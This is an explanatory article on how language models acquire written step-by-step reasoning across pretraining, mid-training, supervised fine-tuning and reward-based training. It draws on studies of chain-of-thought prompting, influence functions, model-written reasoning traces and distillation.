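# Where language models learn to write out their reasoning: imitation of worked explanations and reward for step-by-step answers

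## What is visible reasoning, and at which stages of training can a model learn it?

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one and appends it to the text. Visible reasoning, also called chain of thought, is the text of intermediate steps that the model writes on the way to an answer. A model can learn it from two kinds of training signal. An imitation signal raises the probability of text that a person or another program has already written. A reward signal raises the probability of the model's own outputs in proportion to a score.

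In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a model how many apples a cafeteria has if it started with 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. When the prompt began with a similar problem answered by only a number, the model replied 27. When the example answer included the arithmetic, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and correctly replied 9. The training was the same in both cases, and only the example in the prompt differed.

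A model conditions on the text it has already written, so reasoning steps can affect the answer only if they come before it. When Wei and colleagues had models give the answer first and the reasoning second, accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning at all.

### Ability, habit and quality

The question of where a model learned to reason in writing combines three questions, and the evidence on each is different: whether the model can write out steps at all, whether it does so without being asked, and whether the steps lead to right answers.

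The apples problem shows that ability differs from habit, since the model could write the steps but did not when given a bare-number example to follow. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measures the habit more directly, by requesting only the final answer and counting the replies that run past 16 tokens. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, models gave such long replies to 43% of questions on average, with individual models ranging from 0% to 100%. Length is only a rough measure of reasoning, though the long replies often did contain some. Differences in ability are unlikely to explain such a wide range, because most current models can presumably write out a sum when told to.

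A model can also learn to write out reasoning steps without the steps being sound. The smaller models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2022 wrote chains that were "fluent but illogical", and they scored lower when they wrote these chains than when they answered directly.

Written reasoning can be judged by its answer and by its steps. The same researchers read 50 chains of reasoning from one model that ended in a right answer, and found the steps sound in all but two, which had reached the answer by coincidence. Of 50 chains that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were almost correct, with a calculation error or one missing step. A right answer was therefore good evidence of sound steps, but a wrong answer was a much weaker guide to how flawed the steps were.

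### The stages that imitate text

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. Few developers publish what they used, so the handiest example is Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI whose datasets are all public. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, list about 5.9 trillion tokens: 76% web pages, 14% academic documents, 7% computer code, and most of the remainder mathematical web pages and papers. People wrote most of this, presumably with some machine-written pages among the more recent ones. The team used a classifier to score the web pages for quality, then dropped weak pages and repeated the best ones, but those scores did not measure whether a page's statements or sums were correct. Training adjusts the model to lower the next-token loss:

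L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and xₜ is the token at position t in the training text. p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ ; θ) is the probability the model gives to that token after reading everything before it, and Σₜ means a sum over all positions. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and becomes more negative as the probability falls, so the minus sign turns it into a penalty. The penalty is about 0.7 for a token given a probability of one in two, and 4.6 for a token given one in a hundred. Lowering L raises the probability the model gives to the actual text. If that text is a worked solution, training pushes the model towards each step, whether or not the step is correct, just as it pushes the model towards each line of a recipe.

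Mid-training uses this same loss on a narrower range of text. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and the later, task-specific training, typically one that mixes code, mathematics and instructions into general text. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024.

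For Olmo 3, this stage covered 100 billion tokens. About 19% was synthetic mathematics, and about 8% was "thinking traces", long stretches of written-out reasoning. Other models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, wrote the traces. For one batch, the team used a program to check the final answers and kept only the traces that got them right, so the data was selected for correctness even though the training loss does not measure it. Over the whole stage, the smaller Olmo model's average mathematics score rose from 23.5 to 59.8, before any reward-based training. A base model released today, meaning one that has not yet gone through fine-tuning or reward-based training, may therefore already have been trained on billions of tokens of another model's reasoning.

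Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also trains the model to imitate text, this time chosen prompts paired with written answers. The loss usually counts only the answer's tokens. People or other models can write the answers. Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned the reasoning version of Olmo 3 on about 2.3 million examples whose reasoning came largely from two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning one model on text from another is called distillation.

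### The stages that reward outputs

With reinforcement learning the text changes hands, because the model now trains on answers that it has written itself. The quantity to raise is the expected reward:

J(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ], where x comes from a set of prompts and y from p(y | x ; θ)

In this formula, x is a prompt, y is a complete answer that the model samples for it, including the steps, and r(x, y) is the answer's score. E is the average over prompts and sampled answers. The parameters θ affect J only through the answers the model samples, so training can raise J only by making high-scoring answers more likely. The formula doesn't require a reference solution, and an answer that the model never samples adds nothing to J. Developers often add constraints to this objective. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind DeepSeek-R1, penalised drift away from an earlier copy of the model, while the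 Olmo team dropped that penalty.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes the reward r from preferences. In the classic form, people compare two answers to the same prompt, a second network called a reward model learns from their choices to score any answer, and the language model is trained to raise that score. The preferences now sometimes come from a model instead of people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reward model for helpfulness trained on 66,000 pairs of answers that an earlier DeepSeek model judged.

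The Olmo team used direct preference optimization, which trains on the preference pairs themselves and needs no reward model. The preferred answer in each pair came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a very small Qwen model. The comparison mattered more than the text of the preferred answers. Further fine-tuning on those answers alone lowered a development model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas training it to favour them over the rejected ones raised the score to 72.9. The method does not fit neatly under either imitation or reward, because other models wrote the text but the model being trained learns from a judgement of which answer is better.

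In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward r comes from an automatic check. For mathematics, software compares the final answer with a known solution and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs the program against tests. Olmo 3 used about 105,000 prompts for this stage. DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a base model without first fine-tuning it on written reasoning, an approach called zero RL. Training raised the resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition.

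### A rating is not a check

RLHF and RLVR reward different things, though people often describe both as "rewarding reasoning". Suppose a model gives two replies to the apples problem. One sets out the subtraction neatly, but makes a mistake in the addition and concludes that there are 10 apples. The other contains only the correct answer, "9". In RLHF, a rater who skims, or a reward model trained on such raters' judgments, may well prefer the neat reply. In RLVR, a check on the final answer gives the neat reply 0 and the bare one 1. The check would also give 1 to a reply full of nonsense that happened to end in 9, because it doesn't assess the steps.

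A rating can therefore directly reward text that looks like reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues report that preferred answers in such data tend to be much longer than rejected ones, because model judges and common rules of thumb treat more information as more helpful, and that models trained on the pairs learn to write longer answers. They wanted the chat version of Olmo 3 to be brief, so they limited the length gap in its pairs. DeepSeek also balanced the lengths in its pairs, and applied its helpfulness score only to the final summary, not to the reasoning before it. A check on the answer can favour written steps only indirectly, when the steps make correct answers more frequent.

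Actual training runs are less tidy than this, and the name of a stage doesn't reliably indicate what it rewarded. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the reward for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for accuracy and one for format, which the model earned by enclosing its reasoning in designated tags. The prompt template also told the model to think before answering. The model was therefore both told to write out steps and rewarded for doing so, quite apart from accuracy. Neither the instruction nor the format reward called for long reasoning, but the reasoning grew steadily longer over training. In the Olmo 3 run, mathematics prompts went to the checker, while open-ended chat prompts in the same stage went to a language model that rated quality between 0 and 1.

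### One attempt or many

Because a model samples its answers, it can solve a problem on one try and miss it on the next. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is right, so pass@1 is the share the model gets right with a single sample. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) found that OpenAI's Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

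An invented example shows why this matters for reward-based training. A model answers four problems ten times each, and the table gives the number of right answers before training and after each of two kinds of improvement.

| | Problem A | Problem B | Problem C | Problem D | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 32.5% | 75% |
| More reliable | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 72.5% | 75% |
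| Newly able | 10 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 40% | 100% |

The "more reliable" model looks far better to a user, who sees one answer at a time, but it solves no problem that the original could not solve in ten tries. The "newly able" model gains little at pass@1 but solves a problem that the original failed on every try. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) interpret a rise in pass@1 alone as a sign that reward has sharpened an existing capability, and a rise in pass@128 as a sign that it has added a new one.

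Chen and colleagues give an unbiased estimate for values of k below the number of samples. If c of the n samples are right, the estimate is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. For problem B before training, with k = 5, that is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%. A simpler method, computing 1 − 0.8⁵ from the 20% success rate, gives 67%, but Chen and colleagues show that this method is biased.

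Another problem with a large k is that a model that guesses often enough will sometimes get a short numerical answer right by luck. Zhang and colleagues therefore count a sample as correct only if its steps also match the true solution.

### Why commercial models cannot settle the question

Outsiders cannot tell which stage of training taught a leading commercial model to reason, first of all because they do not know what data it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues point out that without knowing the pretraining text, we cannot know which reasoning skills the model had before it was trained with rewards. Downloadable weights do not help much. Ettinger and colleagues observe that the leading open work on RLVR builds on models whose developers disclose neither their pretraining nor their mid-training data. If test questions have leaked into those data, rewards unrelated to correctness can appear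 to work as well as rewards for correct answers.

Disclosure alone would not be enough, because the output of one stage can become training data for another. DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, was first fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of conversational reasoning, then trained with rewards, then fine-tuned on selected outputs of the resulting model, and then trained with rewards again. The second round of fine-tuning used about 800,000 samples, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), and preference scores were used only in the last round of reward training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, describes frontier recipes as a loop in which each stage produces training material for the next. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes fine-tuning data that include successful solutions from preliminary reward-training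 runs.

The loop can also extend back to mid-training. *ReMiT* (2026) uses a reward-trained model as the reference for mid-training, rather than a fine-tuned one, partly because the reward-trained model gives higher probability to connectives such as "First", "But" and "So". A model can thus learn to imitate the effects of reward on another model's prose. For example, part of the fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, an open model, came from DeepSeek-R1.

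Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on computer-generated arithmetic problems, using separate data for each stage, so that they knew every text a model was trained on and could vary one stage at a time. The models had 100 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They also learned only from artificial word problems, so the results alone don't establish that the same holds for a commercial system trained on much of the web.

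## How does predicting human text teach a model to write out steps?

Much published text puts steps between a question and its answer. A textbook that solves 3x + 4 = 19 prints 3x = 15 before x = 5. Forum answers often derive a result before stating it, and comments in code describe what the next few lines work out. A model that learns to predict such text learns the form of a worked answer, a run of short statements joined by words like "so" and "therefore". It also learns to make the inferences from one step to the next. The model has to carry out something equivalent to subtraction to give a high probability to "15" after "3x + 4 = 19, so 3x =", and to the correct number in thousands of similar equations.

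The probability that a model writes certain steps s and then an answer a to a question q splits into two factors:

p(s, a | q) = p(s | q) · p(a | q, s)

The factor p(s | q) is the probability that the model writes those steps after the question. It depends on how often questions in the training text come with worked solutions rather than the bare answers found in a quiz or an answer key. The factor p(a | q, s) is the probability of the answer given the question and the steps. Pretraining can greatly raise p(a | q, s) and still leave p(s | q) low. The resulting model finishes written calculations well but seldom starts one.

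### Why intermediate steps improve the answer

Writing out steps can help a model even though it adds no new information about the world. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace the benefit to the local structure of training text. Most documents cover a few closely related things. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages connect France directly with the climate of its capital. The training text therefore contains each of the two facts many times and the direct connection hardly ever. When asked about the climate of France's capital, a model that first writes that the capital is Paris can use both facts.

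A small invented case puts numbers on this. Let A, B and C be yes-or-no facts, where A influences B and B influences C. Some documents report A with B and others report B with C, but none reports A with C. A holds half the time. B holds with probability 0.9 if A does and 0.2 if A doesn't, and C holds with probability 0.8 if B does and 0.1 if B doesn't. Since A affects C only through B, a predictor that goes through B gets

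P(C | A) = P(C | B) · P(B | A) + P(C | not B) · P(not B | A) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73

A predictor that tries to predict C directly from A has no examples to go on, so it may fall back on how often C holds overall. B holds with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, so C holds with probability 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.485. That is the best guess for someone who knows nothing about A, but it is well below 0.73, the probability of C given A.

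A language model that writes out its steps samples one value for B, writes it down and predicts C from it, instead of doing this sum. A single chain therefore gives 0.8 nine times in ten and 0.1 otherwise, and only the average over many chains is 0.73. Across the cases where A holds and where it doesn't, one chain has a mean squared error of about 0.061, no better than the 0.060 from always predicting 0.485. Averaging ten chains reduces the error to about 0.006. Prystawski and colleagues saw the same pattern in their trained models, where one or two sampled chains did worse than a direct prediction and averages over more than three did better.

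They also prove a version of the claim for longer chains. Their idealised predictor q minimises

R(q) = H(p, q) + H(u, q)

where p is the distribution of the training text, u is the uniform distribution over all possible sequences, and H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, meaning the average of −log q over text drawn from p. For facts that appear together, the best q is a blend of the true conditional probability and the uniform one. For facts that never appear together, the training text contributes nothing and q is simply uniform, or 0.5 for a yes-or-no fact. Suppose the blend pulls every local probability in the example a tenth of the way towards 0.5. Then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 become 0.86, 0.77 and 0.14, and the route through B gives 0.68, still much closer to 0.73 than 0.5 is. In general the squared bias of the stepwise estimate is (1 − λ)² times that of the direct one, where λ, between 0 and 1,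 is the weight left on the true probability at the end of the chain.

The proof requires the conditional probabilities to sum to one over the starting values as well as the end values, a condition the A, B, C example doesn't meet. The theorem also doesn't explain why the transformers the team trained fell back on the overall rate, like the 0.485 above, for unseen pairs.

The team built random networks of 100 yes-or-no variables with mostly strong dependencies and kept the ten best suited to the test. From each network they generated a million training samples, written as lines such as "X42=1". A sample normally held one variable and its neighbours within some distance, with a fifth of them dropped at random. They kept 25 pairs of related but non-adjacent variables from appearing in the same sample. They trained a model of about 33 million parameters from scratch on each network's samples,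 then measured the probability it assigned to one variable in a held-out pair given the other.

They obtained that probability in three ways. In direct prediction, the model gives the target variable's value immediately. In scaffolded generation, the experimenters list the intermediate variables in order, and the model fills in their values before reaching the target. In free generation, the model selects which variables to write down and continues until it names the target. As a control, the team also had the model fill in an equal number of irrelevant variables.

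| Contents of each training sample | Do steps help with unseen pairs? | Squared error of direct prediction on pairs seen together |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in the true network | Yes | 0.003–0.004 |
| Neighbours in a different network | No | 0.052–0.056 |
| Nearly all variables | Not substantially | 0.013 |

With true neighbourhoods, free generation did about as well as scaffolded generation, and both clearly beat direct prediction. Generating irrelevant variables did not help, so the gain came from the content of the steps and not from the extra text. Steps were unnecessary for pairs the model had seen together, because direct prediction was already almost perfect on them. When the samples followed the wrong network, variables that appeared together barely influenced one another, so the model had no reliable links to chain.

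Local data also reduced the amount of training needed. With local training, the performance of free generation levelled off after about 200 million tokens. A model trained on nearly all variables at once, including the held-out pairs, needed about 650 million tokens to predict as well directly.

This explains why steps are useful better than it explains why a model writes them. Every training sample named its target variable at the top and gave the target's value last, after the other variables. The model copied that layout when it generated text freely, but ordinary text is far less uniform.

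### Tracing written reasoning back to documents

To find out what large models take from ordinary documents, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used influence functions. The direct test would be to remove a document, retrain the model and see how its answer changes, but nobody can afford to do that for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the change from the finished model:

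influence of x = − ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x ; θ)

Here L(x ; θ) is the loss on document x, f(θ) is the log-probability of the answer under study, and ∇ is the gradient, the list of rates at which a quantity changes with each parameter. H is now the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes the curvature of the loss. The product −H⁻¹ ∇L(x ; θ) estimates how the parameters would move if the document counted slightly more in training, and multiplying by ∇f(θ) converts that movement into a change in the answer's log-probability. A document with a high positive score made the answer more likely. The full Hessian of a large model is too big to compute, so the team approximated it with a method called EK-FAC.

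The study applied its method to two Cohere models, the 7-billion and 35-billion-parameter versions of Command R, and to 5 million documents sampled from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were two-step arithmetic problems like (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving simple linear equations.

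For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents in 55% of cases for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. For reasoning questions, the team found the answer there twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. The influential documents for these questions tended instead to apply the same procedure to other numbers. Documents showing how to compute a slope in code or mathematics appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Pages from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, appeared among the top documents about ten times as often as expected by chance.

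The same documents also tended to help with many questions of one type. In a plain-language account of the work, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues describe two questions with the same layout and procedure but different numbers. The influence scores of all 5 million documents for these two questions had a correlation of 0.89. The correlation fell to 0.55 for a pair with the same task but different layouts, and averaged 0.06 or less between factual questions. Layout evidently accounts for part of the effect, but probably not all of it, because similar-looking questions that needed no reasoning mostly showed no such correlation.

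Ruis and colleagues discuss a rival explanation, that the model might have retrieved its answers from rare documents outside the small sample of pretraining data they scored. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, however, they found the results of individual steps within the sample, in documents that had not ranked as influential. This makes pure retrieval less plausible but doesn't rule it out. A more important limit for the question of origins is that fine-tuned versions of the models wrote the answers, often after an instruction to think step by step, and the scores did not cover the fine-tuning data. The study therefore provides evidence about which pretraining documents support the reasoning, but not about how often the base model would have started to reason.

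Two studies from November 2026 suggest caution in tracing what a model learned to individual documents. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, removed all training text with a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and checked that a model trained without that text failed to learn the property. They then tested whether influence functions pointed to the removed text. High-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain the property. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, used a different method that follows the training updates one by one. Over a full training run, its scores predicted the effect of removing data little better than chance. Over stretches of 100 updates, the predictions were accurate, but the rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to a second run with a different random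 seed, although patterns across whole categories of text did. The Command R study is therefore stronger evidence that procedural text matters than that a particular page taught the model to compute slopes.

Lee and colleagues also measured the effect of removing training text, which influence functions only estimate. They trained small models on a mixture of web text and four kinds of arithmetic text: worked examples, isolated facts such as 412 + 6 = 418, descriptions in sentences, and traces in the style of code. The models trained on problems that multiply and then add, and were tested on 200 problems that add and then multiply, such as (7 + 45) × 3. When a model with 152 million parameters was just beginning to solve the test problems, the team continued its training with one kind of text removed.

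| Text deleted | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random selection of equal size | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Isolated facts | 126 |
| Code-style traces | 139 |
| Descriptions in sentences | about 144 |

The worked examples were indispensable, but they were also the only text in the same format as the test. Deleting them removed practice at both the layout and the reasoning, so the result doesn't show how much each mattered. Code seemed to help less directly. Two smaller models saw no arithmetic in pretraining. After a short phase of arithmetic training, the one pretrained on code solved 130 test problems and the one pretrained on web text solved 26. This is a single comparison, but it fits the prominence of code among the influential documents for Command R.

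### Asking a base model for steps

The first demonstrations that models could write useful steps relied on prompts. In 2022 Wei and colleagues put solved examples in the prompt, known as few-shot prompting, which leaves open how much of the method came from the examples. The same year, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples with the instruction "Let's think step by step", a form of zero-shot prompting. Wang and Zhou's *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting* (2024) reports that this kind of prompt raised base models' scores on GSM8K, from 34.8% to 75.1% for Google's PaLM-2 Large and from 9.9% to 17.5% for the much smaller Mistral-7B.

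In at least one experiment, the instruction "Think step by step" owed much of its effect to the kind of text that had surrounded it in training, rather than to its meaning. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" throughout a 10-billion-token portion of Olmo 3's mid-training text, then trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the edited text from an earlier checkpoint. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the edit raised accuracy with the prompt "Think duck duck goose" from 6% to 17%. The model trained on the edited text scored 15% with "Think step by step", presumably because earlier pretraining had already tied that phrase to worked solutions. Accuracy was low throughout, but the nonsense phrase worked as well as the original.

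### Steps among the less likely continuations

A model can also learn from its prompt, so a stricter test is to give a base model only a question and look at the other answers it might have written. Wang and Zhou did this by changing the decoding, the procedure that picks tokens from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. They instead started a separate answer with each of the ten most likely first tokens, then continued greedily.

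One GSM8K question asks for the price of 16 glasses when a glass costs $5 and every second one costs 60% of that. When PaLM-2 Large always picked the most likely next token, it answered "$60.00" with no working. When it started from the tenth-ranked first token instead, its answer began "We can calculate", worked through the discount and reached the correct $64. The most likely continuation usually went straight to an answer, and steps appeared in continuations that started with lower-ranked tokens.

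The model's probabilities also tended to favor one final answer more strongly when the continuation contained steps. For each continuation, the researchers measured the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position in the final answer, then averaged the gaps. The average was 0.994 for the worked answer to the glasses question and 0.029 for the greedy one. When they chose the continuation with the largest average gap for each of the first 100 GSM8K questions, 88% of the chosen texts contained steps. Over the whole benchmark, this method raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 34.8% to 63.2%, close to the 67.8% of the version that Google had fine-tuned on instructions. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 9.9% to 25.1%.

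Ordinary random sampling was much less effective. A majority vote over ten samples gave 40.6% and 12.9%, because the models assigned such high probability to starting with a direct answer that few samples began any other way. In the notation above, p(s | q) was small even where p(a | q, s) was high.

With this hidden ability, the models found correct chains when a solution needed one or two steps, but they struggled with three or more. In longer puzzles they lost track of which statements were true, and in nested sums they ignored the brackets and calculated from left to right. Worked examples in the prompt did more to teach the models how to solve such tasks.

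Wang and colleagues repeated the idea in October 2026 on Olmo 3, whose training text is public, and needed only one fixed opening for all questions. They started every reply with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay", then let the base model continue. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained with rewards for correct answers. The replies were longer, but length alone does not explain the gain, since some other openings produced replies twice as long and scored below the model with no fixed opening. In a separate test, "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave about 70% accuracy, against 38% without it, but inserting it at any of the next four paragraphs lowered accuracy.

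The effect came from Olmo's mid-training text, in which "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces, so the model was largely imitating other models rather than people. The team replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout that text and retrained. Starting the reply with "Chicken" then gave 37.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text. When the model trained on the unedited text was given a factorisation problem and started with "Chicken", it invented a puzzle about chicken nuggets. In another edit, the team used "Okay" to introduce questions in the training text. Starting a reply with "Okay" then led the model to write a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%. These edits are the most direct evidence here that models learn through next-token prediction which openings lead to reasoning. However, the team found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B,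 whose training data differ.

### Self-correction during pretraining

When Olmo's replies opened with "Okay", 97% of them contained phrases for checking a result. Many people associate such checking with reward-based training, partly because DeepSeek described reflection as emerging there. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at Essential AI looked for it earlier, during pretraining. They gave 40 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, problems in mathematics, code, logic and trivia, along with a chain of reasoning that led to a wrong answer. The text ended with "Wait," and the model had to continue from there.

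In one version of the test, other models had planted small errors in sound reasoning, and 231 of the 240 combinations of six datasets and 40 checkpoints showed at least one recovery. In the other version, the faulty reasoning was the model's own, and 154 combinations showed at least one. One recovery per dataset is a weak standard, and the study counted any right answer as reflection, even if the model had ignored the faulty steps and started again. The trends over training are more informative. On GSM8K with planted errors, accuracy rose with the logarithm of pretraining compute, with a correlation of 0.84. With the model's own errors, the correlation was only 0.26 for accuracy but 0.75 for explicitly saying that something was wrong. The own-error test was hard by design, because it used only questions that every checkpoint of a given size had failed, but later checkpoints still became much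 better at flagging their mistakes than at repairing them.

The models' recovery from planted errors depended partly on the prompt. With no cue, they still recovered from some errors, and did so more often as pretraining went on. They recovered far more often when the prompt included "Wait, I made a mistake", and "Wait," alone gave results in between. When a model followed "Wait," by naming an error, it recovered about as often as with the full sentence. Otherwise, it recovered about as often as with no cue.

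In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) counted how often models write "wait" in their solutions to MATH-500 problems without being given the word. In Olmo 3, the rate rose about a hundredfold, from 0.04 per thousand tokens after the first stage of pretraining to 4.03 after mid-training, when reasoning traces entered the data. Essential AI had found self-correction in the OLMo-2 family, but that family's finished 7-billion-parameter base model wrote "wait" only 0.16 times per thousand tokens.

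The two findings are compatible because a model can continue sensibly after "Wait," but almost never write the word itself. Kou and colleagues compared existing checkpoints and did not edit the data, so the timing suggests a cause but doesn't prove it. Counting one word also misses any checking that a model phrases differently. They used two language models to judge such behaviour, and one showed the opposite trend to human experts' labels. Essential AI also used a language model to detect explicit reflection, and compared its results with human labels on three datasets. The model missed between a quarter and two-fifths of the cases but was nearly always right about the ones it flagged.

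*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* notes that PaLM-2 and Mistral usually gave a bare answer to a plain question, whereas many current models write out their reasoning unasked, some even with their reasoning mode switched off. Training on text prediction pushes p(s | q), the probability that a model writes out steps after a question, towards the frequency with which worked solutions follow similar questions in the training data. To make steps the default, developers have to change the text that the model imitates or add a score that favours replies with steps.

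## Who wrote the worked solutions that models imitate?

People wrote the first large collections of step-by-step solutions used for training. In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017) built a set of about 100,000 algebra problems, now known as AQuA, each with a written explanation of the answer. They started with 34,202 multiple-choice questions like those in graduate admissions tests, which many websites publish with explanations. They then showed crowdworkers five of these questions at a time and asked them to pick one and write a similar question with a new answer and explanation. This added 70,318 problems.

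The team wanted a model to find the series of arithmetic operations that solves a problem. The question and answer alone left too many possible series, and their program could not learn the task without the explanations, which narrowed the search. The workers' submissions varied in quality. One explanation begins "To solve this easiest way is just put the value", and some workers changed only the numbers in the question they had picked.

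Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, criticised AQuA for its repeated templates and weak quality control, and commissioned the 8,500 problems of GSM8K. Freelancers wrote the first thousand, and the data-labelling company Surge AI organised the rest. The writers were told to explain their work as fully as possible, each in their own style. Other workers then re-solved every problem, and the team repaired or dropped the ones where the answers disagreed. People wrote the explanations, but GPT-3 supplied draft questions that the writers could use unchanged, and software added the notes that let a calculator fill in each result.

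Those explanations greatly improved the answers. A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems after fine-tuning on the full solutions, but only 5.2% after fine-tuning to give the answer alone. However, Cobbe and colleagues guessed that their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, would need at least a hundred times more data, or about 750,000 solutions, to solve 80% of the problems. DeepSeek later fine-tuned R1 on a similar number of samples, 800,000, most of which came from a model.

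### Models as authors

A developer who has a model that sometimes solves a problem can sample many solutions and keep those that end in the right answer. *Why We Think* (2025), a review of methods that let models reason for longer, describes fine-tuning on such solutions as a rudimentary form of reinforcement learning. The arithmetic shows why. Let q(y | x) be the probability that the model writing the solutions, usually called the teacher, gives solution y to problem x, and let r(x, y) be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The solutions that survive the filter follow the distribution

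q(y | x, r = 1) = q(y | x) · r(x, y) / q(r = 1 | x)

where q(r = 1 | x) is the teacher's accuracy on that problem. Suppose a teacher writes out steps in half of its replies, and is right 80% of the time with steps and 40% of the time without. Out of 100 replies, the filter keeps 40 with steps and 20 without. Steps now appear in two-thirds of the text instead of half. A second model, the student, then learns this higher rate through ordinary next-token prediction. The student's loss contains no reward, but the filter has already applied one.

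By late 2024, models had written almost all of the specialised mathematics text used in the mid-training of at least one open model, OLMo 2. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its developers' report, gives the size of each source. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to detect whether a model has trained on a given text, lists each source's origin.

| Source of mathematics text | Tokens | Origin |
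|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM-MIND | 6.48 billion | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| MathCoder2 and similar synthetic books | 3.87 billion | Existing synthetic collections, filtered by a classifier that learned from GPT-4o's labels |
| TuluMath | 230 million | GPT-4o |
| Dolmino SynthMath | 28.7 million | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |

These four sources account for about 10.6 billion of the 10.7 billion tokens in the mathematics collection, which made up about a fifth of the smallest mid-training mixture, of 50 billion tokens. The rest includes the GSM8K training problems, so the human-written solutions of 2021 are still in the data, alongside far more model-written mathematics. Anyone who fine-tunes OLMo 2 on GSM8K is therefore training it again on the same solutions.

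Many reward-training experiments start from Alibaba's Qwen models, which have a similar history on a larger scale. According to the Qwen3 technical report (2025), Alibaba used Qwen2.5 models, including versions specialised in mathematics and code, to generate trillions of tokens of pretraining text, such as textbooks and questions with answers. Alibaba has not released that text. Ettinger and colleagues point out that it has not released a base model for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 either, so outsiders cannot test what that model could do before fine-tuning.

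With Olmo 3, the borrowed text changed from worked solutions to long reasoning traces. The team deliberately included these in mid-training to prepare the model for later stages. This now seems to be normal practice. In his lecture *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026), who worked on the Olmo models, describes reasoning traces as part of mid-training in general. He considers it unclear whether any "true base model" with minimal ability to write out reasoning still exists, either in public or inside the laboratories.

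### How an earlier reward reaches a base model

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had both been trained on preferences before they wrote mathematics for OLMo 2. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, the main teachers for Olmo 3's fine-tuning, had been trained with rewards for correct answers. Rewards had therefore shaped the text before any student model imitated it.

A recent base model that reasons at length before any reward-based training of its own may have picked up the habit from a reward-trained model whose outputs were in its training data. Its reasoning therefore does not establish the common claim that predicting human text is enough to teach the habit. Similarly, if reward-based training adds little to such a model, that does not show that reward is ineffective, because some of its effects may have arrived earlier through the data. The base versions of OLMo 2 and GPT-3 come from the same stage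 of training, but they are very different starting points for an experiment.

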